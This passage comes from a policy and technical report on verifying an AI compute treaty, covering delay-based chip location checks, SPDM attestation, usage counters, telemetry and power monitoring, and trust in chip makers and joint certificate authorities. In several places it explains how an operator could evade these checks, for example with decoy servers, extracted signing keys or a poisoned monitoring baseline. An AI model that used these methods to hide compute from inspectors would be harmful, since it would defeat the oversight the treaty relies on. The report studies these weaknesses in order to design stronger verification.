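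Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the distance limit on rented cloud servers using RIPE Atlas, a public network of probes that measure internet delays. For a server with a Blackwell B200, the fastest reply to a probe took 0.79 ms. If the signal travelled at fibre speed, as they assumed, the server was within 79 km of that probe (118 km at vacuum speed). They discarded one of the 169 probes, whose reply seemed to have travelled faster than light, presumably because the probe's registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoy sites.

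The results depend on having landmarks nearby. For an older V100, the tightest limit was 298 km. For a machine in Sofia, the researchers first measured delays to 30 landmarks with known positions. The best limit was 3,168 km, which was too loose to rule out Reykjavik.

The probes timed the server's network port, not the GPU, so an operator could leave a cheap server at the declared site to answer them and keep the GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay add a fingerprint, a pattern of tiny memory delays specific to each chip, and argue that it prevents this. It would do so only if the chip itself had to send the fingerprint in the timed reply, and in their tests the fingerprint was not part of that reply.

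### What SPDM adds, and its missing clock

SPDM already supplies two parts of such an exchange, the landmark's fresh nonce and the device's signature. The landmark could collect the certificates and opening messages beforehand, measure the time between sending the request for a signature and receiving the reply, and check the signature afterwards. The operator's machine would relay the messages, which can only add delay.

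SPDM does not guarantee a quick response. Its time limits exist so that a requester knows when to give up on a device, and a device that takes a second to sign can still comply. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how long real devices take to respond.

The most detailed timings come from Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*. They emulated a simple random number generator on a desktop processor and timed each SPDM message. The whole start-up with certificates took about 66 ms, but most of that can happen before the timed part of a location check. Producing a signed set of measurements, which can't be done beforehand, took the device about 3.5 ms. Fetching the measurements one at a time made little difference.

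A newer test used a real GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI software in confidential virtual machines, reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of an Intel virtual machine with an Nvidia H200. The verifier ran on the same machine, so there was no network delay. The figure includes the processor's report and most of the verification as well as the GPU's signature. Nobody seems to have published a time for the GPU's signature alone.

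| What took the time | Time | Limit in a vacuum | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned reply from the B200 server | 0.79 ms | 118 km | 79 km |
| Signing on the emulated device | 3.5 ms | 525 km | 350 km |
| The 30 ms example | 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |
| Full SPDM start-up on the emulated device | 66 ms | 9,900 km | 6,600 km |
| Full attestation with an H200 | 1,161 ms | None | None |

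The last row has no limit because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Light in a vacuum can travel that distance and back in about 133 ms, so a slower reply doesn't rule out any location.

Slow signing makes the limit looser without making it false. The measured time is the sum of travel, signing and everything else:

*t* = *t*(travel) + *t*(signing) + *t*(other)

If a 30 ms reply includes 20 ms of signing, the signal travelled for at most 10 ms and the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. A landmark that measures only the total time will calculate a limit of 4,500 km, which is correct but looser. Subtracting the 20 ms is safe only if the chip can never sign faster. An operator who found a way to sign in 5 ms could move the chip 3,750 km away, and the calculation would still give 1,500 km. The *EnclaveX* times also had a standard deviation of 31 ms, equivalent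 to about 4,700 km, so subtracting an average would not help much.

SPDM could keep slow signatures out of the timed exchange, though this is an inference from its design and not a published proposal. The landmark could first open an encrypted session with the chip, without timing it, and then time one short message inside the session. The session keys already identify the chip, so the timed reply needs no signature. On the emulated device of Alves and colleagues, handling a small request inside a session took 13.8 microseconds, equivalent to about 2 km of distance.

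Current chips can't do this, since the driver already holds Hopper's only session. Nvidia would have to write firmware that accepts a second session and never releases that session's keys to a machine nearer the landmark. Because the reply is unsigned, the other state would also have to trust the landmark not to forge it.

On the five-step scale, a coarse check that a chip is in the right part of the world needs only a profile and a set of landmarks. A tighter check needs new firmware but not a new protocol.

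### Who runs the landmarks

The servers are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the delay method for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald use its cost figures of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

Deciding who operates the landmarks is harder. Anyone who controls a landmark can report false times, and anyone who secretly moves one can make a distant chip look close. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmarks. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a third party certified by the US government, to avoid conflicts of interest. China would probably not accept either operator for chips on its territory, since its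 authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors.

Two states could each run their own landmarks, but to be useful, these would have to be near the other state's data centres, where that state controls the buildings and cables. The landmarks could be placed in embassies and consulates, or each data centre could contain a sealed server that both sides have examined.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip and describes a location check that a government unwilling to disclose its sites might accept. The device would contact a landmark anonymously, then sign only a limited statement, such as that it is in an allowed area. In SPDM terms, the chip would be the requester, so the inspector would rely on the chip's clock and firmware as well as its key.

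All of these arrangements assume that the signing key has not been extracted from the chip, which Scher and Thiergart call the main security issue for location checks. If an operator extracts the key, a decoy beside the landmark can answer while the chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its manufacturing quirks instead, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). The verifier sends a random seed, and the chip runs a program whose output depends on both the seed and tiny differences in the hardware. In a test on 24 H200s, comparing one run with earlier records identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and two runs identified it every time.

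Timing is again the difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide the chip more than 4,000 km away. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem, and they have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport or temperature changes.

Delay checks also can't cover a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. CSET concludes that the checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. Avellar and Grunewald suggest supplementing the checks by picking chips at random by serial number and having their owners deliver them to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace failed GPUs, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study, so removing a few more would be a small burden. Embassy staff would have to watch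 for swapped serial numbers and replicas. SPDM would help them do this without timing measurements, because they could plug the chip into their own computer and check its identity against the treaty's register.

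## Checking a limit on training compute

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be training a forbidden model. Suppose two states agree to report to each other any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act already uses that figure to decide which general-purpose models need safety evaluations (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations.

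### The size of the task

The time *t* that a cluster needs to reach the limit depends on the number of chips *N*, the peak speed *P* of each chip, and the share *u* of that speed that the work achieves:

*t* = 10²⁵ / (*N* × *P* × *u*)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With 16,000 of them at 40% use, *t* is about 1.58 million seconds, or 18 days. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the treaty would also have to specify how to count operations in each format.

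The inspector could handle the volume of data if every chip sent a signed SPDM report once an hour. She would receive 384,000 reports a day. A report with 64 records, each holding a SHA-384 hash, takes about 3.7 kilobytes, so a day's reports would total 1.4 gigabytes. She would have to check four or five signatures a second, which one processor core can do.

Accounting for all the work the chips do is a much bigger problem. Over a year, the same 16,000 chips perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the limit. An inspector who has accounted for 95% of those operations still can't rule out a hidden run that reaches the limit. With 100,000 chips, she would need to account for more than 99%. In the approach Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors must verify enough of it that the remaining operations are too few for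 a violation.

To account for training compute, the inspector needs a complete list of chips, proof that each one runs approved firmware, evidence of which chips are connected, and a trustworthy record of the work done. The table places each requirement on the five-step scale, as inferred from the specifications.

| What she needs | Where the evidence could go | What chips report now | What is missing |
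|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list | SPDM device certificate | A certificate from each chip that answers | A profile for declared chips; neither protocol can find undeclared ones |
| Approved firmware | SPDM firmware and configuration measurements; TDISP's firmware update bit | 64 hashes on Nvidia's Hopper | Nothing new, or a profile if the inspector doesn't accept Nvidia's list |
| Connections | SPDM structured manifest; TDISP's request for direct streams between devices | On Hopper, up to eight GPUs and their switches | New firmware; new silicon where links have no encryption |
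| Work done | SPDM raw measurement or structured manifest; TDISP's device-specific field, though it suits a count poorly | Nothing on any documented AI chip | New firmware; new silicon if the chip has no protected permanent memory |

### The list of chips

An SPDM certificate is a good entry for a register, but DMTF's *SPDM Specification* doesn't require all the information a register needs. It requires a device's own certificate to contain the device's public key and the certificate's serial number, which the issuing authority assigns. It only recommends a field for the device's maker, product name and own serial number, so a treaty profile would have to make that field mandatory.

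DMTF also recommends that the device certificate in the first slot have an expiry date of 31 December 9999, while certificates in the other seven slots can expire and need renewal. Under a treaty, the maker's certificate could identify the chip for life, and the inspectorate could install its own one-year certificate in a spare slot and renew it only after a check.

Certificates can't reveal chips missing from the list, and Rahman's simulation of training split across many small sites shows that a few hundred could be enough for a violation. In one scenario, 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200s each, 544 chips in total, match a 10²⁵-operation run in a single data centre within two years, over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. The hardware costs about $31 million. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so a list that missed one in 7,000 of them would omit enough chips.

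The simulation extrapolates from published experiments. The cheating state would also get a worse model than the headline figure suggests, because each site has so little memory that the developer has to train a small model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations would produce an equally good model. Still, the scenario is a strong reason to register chips and not just clusters, because each of its 34 sites is small enough to avoid registration under a proposed rule that covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

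### Why a firmware hash can't show training

Approved firmware is the easiest of the four to prove, but the proof doesn't show what the chip is doing. If an H100 is idle at midnight and training a model at noon, its reports from those two times contain the same 64 values and differ only in their nonces and signatures.

The host sends the training program to the chip the same way it sends data, after the chip has measured its firmware, so the attestation report doesn't cover the program. The firmware does the same jobs whether the program trains a model, answers a chatbot's users or forecasts the weather. Measuring the firmware again doesn't help, because the code hasn't changed. If the hashes changed with the work, they would no longer match Nvidia's reference values, and every busy chip would fail attestation.

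Even a hash-extend log of the programs that a chip loads would be weak evidence, because an operator could give a program an unfamiliar hash by making a trivial change to it. The log would also not record how long each program ran.

### Which chips work together

The rule limits a single run, so the inspector has to distinguish one run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations from ten unrelated runs of a tenth the size. Knowing which chips can exchange data quickly would help, but no single component can sign a map of a whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a host processor can detect only its own server's connections, and that network cards and switches can detect only the devices attached directly to them.

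The inspector could assemble the map from the chips' signed reports. Each chip would list, in its structured manifest, the identity hashes of the chips it shares encryption keys with. In a server with eight GPUs, each chip's list of seven neighbours would take 336 bytes. Every link would appear in the reports from both ends, so a link that appeared in only one would be a reason to visit. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt the links between them, so they might need only new firmware. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt theirs, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random challenges between chips as a weaker substitute.

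Links between servers are harder to check, because the network cards would also have to report which devices they communicate with. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could cheat by tampering with only a few devices, which could carry averaged training updates between clusters that appear separate.

### A signed usage counter

Some Intel Xeon processors already report usage under an SPDM signature. Intel On Demand lets their owners switch on extra features after purchase. The processor provides a "meter certificate" with usage figures for the enabled features, so that Intel can charge by consumption, as Box (2022) explains in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, a Linux kernel patch.

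According to Intel's documentation, the certificate starts with the processor's inventory number and the unit of time, normally one second. It then gives a running total of the time the processor has been powered, which only ever increases, followed by a four-character code and a separate total for each feature. The processor answers SPDM 1.0 requests, and one of its two measurements is a hash of the permanent memory that holds this certificate. A customer who doubts the bill can read the certificate, hash it and compare the result with a signed measurement requested from the processor.

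The design would need changes for a treaty:

- It counts seconds, not operations.
- It has only one certificate slot, so a treaty body couldn't install its own chain.
- Intel's software has a separate option for "live unattested meter data", as Box (2024) shows in *tools/arch/x86/intel_sdsi*. The signature therefore covers a stored copy, which may lag behind the live figure.

It is also a feature of a main processor, and none of the AI chip makers' documents describes an equivalent.

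An AI chip could report its usage count directly instead of a hash of it. Nvidia's network devices already report a raw number for another purpose. According to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one of their SPDM measurements is a 32-bit number that records whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset. A usage counter would need 64 bits and a coarse unit. If an H100 counted single operations at full speed, a 64-bit counter would overflow in about five hours, but in units of a trillion operations it would outlast the chip.

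The firmware would also need something to count. Nvidia's GPUs track how busy they are, but a busy chip may run far below its peak speed. If the treaty counted every busy second as if the chip were running at peak speed, the 16,000 H100s would appear to reach the limit in about 7 days instead of 18, and an honest operator would object. Counting the arithmetic actually performed is fairer, though it might require new silicon if the chip has no suitable internal counter.

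With such a counter in place, let *cᵢ* be the reading from chip *i*, in trillions of operations, at the start *t₁* and end *t₂* of a period. Let *V* be the declared work that inspectors have verified. The unexplained work is

*W* = 10¹² × Σ (*cᵢ*(*t₂*) − *cᵢ*(*t₁*)) − *V*

The state has shown compliance if *W* stays below 10²⁵. A slow run could last two years, so the inspector has to carry the remainder forward from one period to the next. Baker and colleagues suggest establishing *V* by rerunning random segments of the declared work on chips that both sides trust. They caution that a state might fake results it never computed, and that catching this takes further tests.

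### Attesting the program and its GPUs together

The alternative is to verify the program itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that does this for safety tests of AI models (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). In such a test, the company wants to keep its model secret, the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, and the public wants to know that the published score belongs to the model it is using.

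The test runs inside a trusted execution environment. The environment starts from a published software image, creates a key pair, and produces a signed attestation of the image and the public key. The company and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt their material so that only this environment can read it. The audit code runs in a sandbox, so it can't interfere with the software that produces the attestation, and it returns one overall result. The environment then signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log. When users later talk to the model, they can get another attestation with each answer that links the answer to the audited model and its result.

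The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors and no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit in memory, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Protected environment | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
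| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The paper's main cost figure is 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but this seems to compare the GPU with an unprotected processor. Based on the prices in the table, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the cost came from not using a GPU, and protected Blackwell GPUs have since reduced the overhead for generating text to a few percent.

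A version for training would replace the test result with a description of the run. The approved software would collect the GPUs' signed evidence *E* and hash it together with the inspector's nonce *n*, the training code, the model's weights before and after (*w₀* and *w₁*), and the number of tokens processed, *k*:

*r* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *E* ‖ H(code) ‖ H(*w₀*) ‖ H(*w₁*) ‖ *k*)

The processor would sign *r* in its own report, as it can for a device's evidence. For a model that uses all *p* of its parameters on every token, training takes about 6 × *p* × *k* operations. A model with 160 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 10 trillion tokens. This scheme is an inference from the audit design. For one server, it needs an agreed profile and new software, but no change to the chips.

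Developers change their training code constantly and keep it secret, so inspectors couldn't approve every version. They could instead approve only an outer layer that runs the code in a sandbox and counts the tokens it passes in. But the code could store those tokens and train on them several times, which would be hard for the outer layer to detect because Nvidia's profiling tools don't trace work in confidential mode. A usage counter on the GPU would reveal the extra passes.

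The scheme is also hard to scale. Nvidia documents a limit of eight GPUs per confidential virtual machine, so a run on 16,000 GPUs would need 2,000 virtual machines, each signing a report that covers its own part of the run and identifies the virtual machines it worked with. For now, the scheme is much better suited to auditing one server than to checking the training runs the treaty covers.

### Chips that never report

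If a registered chip stops reporting for a month, a usage counter limits the loss of information, because its running total will include that month when the chip next reports. Program attestation keeps no running total, so work done outside the approved software leaves no trace, and the inspector knows only that the chip's time is unexplained.

Some chips stop responding permanently because they have broken. One study found a failure rate of about nine in 2,000 a year. At that rate, a state with 120,000 chips would lose about 540 a year, nearly as many as Rahman's scenario requires. Inspectors would have to collect the broken chips or watch their destruction.

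Neither method detects a chip that was never on the list. Licensing could at least make such a chip less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a co-processor that holds a signed certificate, which a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that run out after a set amount of work, which would suit a usage counter. Licensing would require new silicon, so it would not affect the millions of chips already in service. Unless both states shared control over renewals, one could shut down the other's data centres.

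### Work split across sites

A counter's total doesn't depend on where the work happens. In Rahman's scenario, splitting the run wastes 63% of the computation, so the 34 sites together perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match a run of 10²⁵. The counters would include the wasted operations, so their total would far exceed the limit.

The inspector still has to know which sites' operations to add together, since each site performs only about 8 × 10²³. She could add up the operations of every registered chip in the country, but in a state with a million H100s the total would exceed 10²⁸ a year. She would have to account for over 99.9% of that work, and would probably be unable to. A map of fast connections wouldn't help her find the sites either, because they communicate over the ordinary internet and would appear as 34 unrelated small clusters.

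Attested software might reveal the link, because the sites in the scenario combine their copies of the model every 19 training steps. Their reports should contain matching hashes of the weights at those points. An operator could defeat the comparison by changing one number in each copy, and Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised weights as an unsolved problem.

The outer layer could instead cap the data that leaves each virtual machine, much like Scher and Thiergart's pods. The cap would have to be well below 100 megabits per second for each site. That leaves some room for honest use, since a site producing 500,000 tokens a second, at about 20 bits each, needs only 10 megabits per second. But new training methods keep reducing the bandwidth needed, so a cap that works now might not work in three years.

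### Inference that resembles training

A usage counter doesn't distinguish training from inference. A popular chatbot could pass 10²⁵ operations through inference alone, so the inspector would have to verify that inference as part of *V*. Software attestation can rule out training on a server if it shows that the server runs only approved software for answering users, with no code that updates the model.

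A server running the same software as a public chatbot may still be helping to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer then updates it using the ones that score well. The update can happen on other servers. The treaty would have to define whether producing those answers counts toward the limit, and no signed field can settle that.

Researchers have also tried to recognise training from its physical effects. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43–87% of the time on the best-disguised workloads. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, if 16,000 chips were doing honest inference, about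 490 would be wrongly flagged at any moment.

The method also assumes that the operator can't alter or fabricate the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness, because software under the operator's control reads the counters. SPDM could help if new firmware summarised the readings and the chip signed the summary.

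An inspector could instead attach her own sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 running a small model and fitted a monitor only to permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that an operator who secretly ran training while the inspector recorded her baseline could stop the monitor from detecting training without causing any alarms.

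Power readings are a weaker check on total computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation on Nvidia's A100 a power trace could not rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Even with the strongest inspection rights, including rerunning the declared work under observation, it was 5.9%. For the 16,000 H100s, 5.9% of a year's work is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit. Power readings would be more useful alongside a signed counter, since an operator who falsified the counter would also have to keep the power draw consistent with the false total.

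## Who must be trusted: chip makers, certificate issuers and machine owners

An inspector can rely on a signed usage counter, or any other signed report, only if the chip's maker built the chip honestly and its owner has not broken into it. Under a treaty, the maker may have to obey one of the two governments, and the owner is the state under inspection.

### What the maker controls

A verifier checking an Nvidia attestation report relies on the company's root certificate, revocation service, reference values and firmware. Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could misuse each of them.

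Whoever holds the private key behind the root certificate can certify any other key as a genuine chip's. Nvidia could generate a key on a laptop, certify it, and have ordinary software sign attestation reports with it. A state with Nvidia's help could move 10,000 real chips to a secret site while software at the declared site answered attestation requests in their place.

Nvidia could abuse its control of the revocation service in subtler ways. It could list valid chips as revoked, making a compliant state appear to be cheating, or leave a leaked key off the list, letting forged reports pass. It could also switch the service off during a dispute. Even if Nvidia ran the service honestly, the queries might show it which chips someone was checking, and when.

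Nvidia could use reference values to approve a firmware version that contains a hidden function. It could also withdraw approval from the version that a particular country runs, so that every chip there would fail attestation at once.

The chip maker's greatest power comes from controlling the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that secure boot lets the GPU run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so only Nvidia can change the code. Outsiders can't read the firmware's source code, because only the kernel driver is open source, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

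Firmware made specially for one country would normally have its own hash, so an inspector who kept the hashes from every country could notice a version that appeared in only one, even without knowing what it did. This works only if the chip measures its firmware accurately. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware might hide its own changes, because in secure boot the firmware attests to itself. Detecting this could require taking apart the memory that stores the firmware, layer by layer, and scanning it.

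How much this matters depends on who inspects whom. When an American inspector checks Nvidia chips in China, the Chinese government has reason to fear false accusations, spying or a remote shutdown. When a Chinese inspector checks Nvidia chips in the United States, the maker, the owner and the government could all be on the same side, and they could forge a report without attacking any hardware. An American inspecting Huawei chips in China would face the same risk. A check that relies only on the maker's key gives little assurance in the last two cases.

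### The dispute over the H20

China publicly made a complaint of this kind on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The state news agency Xinhua linked the summons to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May.

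Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a means of remote access or control. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a backdoor for the government, in which security researchers found basic flaws. Nvidia contends that any hidden control would likewise help hackers. The company accepts optional software that customers control, such as monitoring and diagnostic tools, but rejects controls built into the chip.

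Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the company had no easy way to prove it. Attestation would not have settled the question, because a passing report shows that an H20 runs firmware approved by Nvidia, the company under suspicion. Source code would have helped more, but the regulator would still have had to confirm that the chips ran that code and that their circuits contained nothing extra.

Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Washington had only recently reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. A year later, China was letting in the more powerful H200 under case-by-case import licences, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent (James, *H200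 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

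Security was probably not China's only motive, since James also describes a drive for semiconductor independence and a market that domestic chips now dominate. If that continues, more of China's computing will run on chips whose certificates trace back to a Chinese company. American inspectors would then have the same doubts about those chips that the Chinese regulator had about the H20.

The dispute also suggests that, among treaty mechanisms, location checks and licences that stop a chip when they expire would meet the most resistance. Even if both governments agreed to them openly, they are much closer than signed reports to the tracking and remote shutdown in the regulator's complaint. A signed report gives nobody control over a chip. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure hardly applies to signed reports, but it does apply to licences, since a thief who stole the licensing key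 could hold whole data centres to ransom.

### Certificates from a joint authority

A treaty does not have to use the maker's certificates for every check. The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity describes how a data-centre operator can put its own certificate in one of a chip's spare slots. Operators want this because one root certificate is simpler to manage than one for each supplier, and because having their own root limits the damage if someone steals a supplier's root key. The draft also allows several outside bodies to certify the same device at once, and each verifier chooses which certificate the device should use for a given report.

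The same arrangement could serve two governments. What follows is an inference from the draft, not a published treaty proposal. The two governments would set up a joint authority and split its signing key, so that neither could issue a certificate alone. Enrolling a chip would then take five steps:

1. An inspector from each state connects the chip to a computer that both sides have examined, and the computer checks the maker's certificate chain and its revocation status.
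2. The computer sends the draft's extra SPDM command, which contains a fresh 32-byte nonce and identifies the key that the authority wants to certify.
3. The chip replies with a certificate request inside a token that it signs with a key the maker has already certified. The token also lists what the new key depends on, such as random values from the owner or a hash of replaceable code.
4. The computer checks the signature, the nonce and the list.
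5. The authority issues its certificate, and the computer loads it into a spare slot with SPDM's SET_CERTIFICATE message.

From then on, an inspector would specify that slot in each request and check the certificate chain up to the authority's root. The draft doesn't require a device to store the intermediate certificates, so the authority would have to supply them separately.

The work would be tedious but manageable. If each chip took five minutes, a pair of inspectors would need about 8,300 hours to check 100,000 chips, so ten pairs could finish in roughly half a year. Checking chips at the factory, or checking all eight GPUs in a server at once, would take less time.

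The authority needs to rely on the maker's root key only at enrolment. The Open Compute Project notes that trust in the vendor's certificate system need not extend past the time of issue. If someone stole Nvidia's root key in 2030, chips enrolled in 2029 would still have certificates that the thief could not forge. The maker would keep other powers, as the table shows.

| What a dishonest maker might do | With only the maker's certificate | With a joint certificate as well |
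|---|---|---|
| Certify a key on a laptop as a new chip | The false chip passes | The false chip fails, unless it also deceives the inspectors at enrolment |
| Revoke an honest chip | The chip fails | The chip still passes, if the authority keeps its own revocation list |
| Approve firmware with a hidden function | The chip passes | The chip passes, unless the authority keeps its own list and finds the function |
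| Keep a copy of the secret it put in the chip | The copy can sign false reports | The copy can still sign false reports |
| Build circuits or firmware that misreport measurements | The false report passes | The false report still passes |

Because of the last two rows, a joint certificate can't replace trust in the maker. The authority certifies a key that the chip already has, and the maker chose that key, or the secret it is derived from, at the factory. A copy of the key on a laptop would produce the same signatures as the chip, and none of the five steps would reveal the copy.

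Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, partly solves this problem because its local identity key depends in part on random values that someone can add after delivery. At enrolment, each state's inspector could supply half of these values, so that neither the maker nor either government would know them all. If the owner later added new values, the key would change and the joint certificate would stop working, which an inspector would notice. But this too relies on the maker to build circuits that use the added values as the published design specifies.

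A joint certificate needs a profile and new firmware for the extra command, but no new protocol. Someone would also have to finish the draft, which still lacks detail on how to load certificates or request them during attestation.

### Who approves firmware and cancels keys

The authority would also need its own list of acceptable firmware, or it would still depend on the maker's. Countersigning the maker's CoRIM file of reference values would add little if nobody had checked what the hashes represent. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce the values themselves by emulating a compliant start-up inside a trusted execution environment and recording the resulting measurements. Neither side would then have to trust the maker's values, and the inspected state would not have to hand over private code.

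For Nvidia's chips, the two sides would first have to know what each of the 64 measurements covers. They would also have to decide whether the firmware is safe, which they can't determine from a hash. The obvious way would be to read the source code, which would require Nvidia's consent. Baker and colleagues argue that such disclosures may harm companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs.

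A chip that accepts any firmware update signed by Nvidia will accept a bad one if Nvidia signs it. A treaty could require a second signature from the joint authority. Existing chips would need at least new firmware to enforce that, and new silicon if the read-only code has to check the second signature. A rule that is easier to implement would let chip makers issue updates freely but treat any unapproved firmware hash as grounds for a visit.

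Revoking certificates is as much a political problem as a technical one, and the Open Compute Project leaves it outside the scope of its draft. If either state could cancel a certificate alone, it could quickly discredit the other's data centres. If both had to agree, a cheating state could keep the certificates for its leaked keys valid by refusing. One compromise would be to let either state suspend a chip's certificate for 30 days while both sides examine the chip, and to require both signatures for a permanent cancellation. A suspended chip should keep working, because otherwise suspension would become the kill switch that Nvidia and the Chinese regulator both reject.

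### When the suspect owns the machine

Chip makers make their security promises with ordinary customers in mind. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users from outside attackers, while a treaty would have to treat the users themselves as possible attackers. The inspected state can keep a chip for years, take it to a laboratory, and destroy a few hundred others while learning how they work.

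Processor and GPU makers don't promise to withstand every physical attack. *SEV-SNP Overview*, Singh's presentation on the technology behind AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists protection against "offline" physical attacks, such as recovering the contents of memory from a machine that someone has just switched off. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's confidential mode covers "basic physical attacks", such as listening on the PCI Express link, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia also relies on the processor to protect the virtual machine's data in the host's memory, so its protection there can't be stronger than Intel's or AMD's.

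Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can defeat the attestation of Intel and AMD processors and, through it, the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. It had taken the same position on an earlier finding in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

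AMD has been more accommodating at least once. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model, but AMD still issued firmware fixes in December 2025. The advisory pairs the fixes with a "platform info" bit, which suggests that a verifier could tell from the processor's report whether a machine has them. A treaty profile could make that bit mandatory. But AMD issued these fixes voluntarily, and a treaty would need to require such fixes.

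The makers' position makes sense commercially, because a cloud company has little to gain by opening its own servers to steal from its customers, and many people would know if it did. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have more to gain and could order its engineers to keep quiet.

The damage to a treaty would fall mostly on claims about what chips computed, which are already the hardest to check. The advisories concern processors, and none reports that anyone has extracted a key from a GPU. An inspector who sends her own nonce to a GPU and checks the signature herself doesn't rely on the host processor to verify the chip's identity or firmware. The scheme for attesting a training program does rely on the processor, because the processor signs the statement about the run.

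### Remedies and what they cost

Better physical protection around the chip would help, even if the chip itself stays the same. O'Gara and colleagues call an enclosure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly see that someone has opened it, and tamper-respondent if opening it triggers a reaction, such as deleting the chip's keys. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough against a state that wants to cheat while staying in the treaty, because that state has to avoid discovery, but a state that no longer cares about discovery can expel the inspectors.

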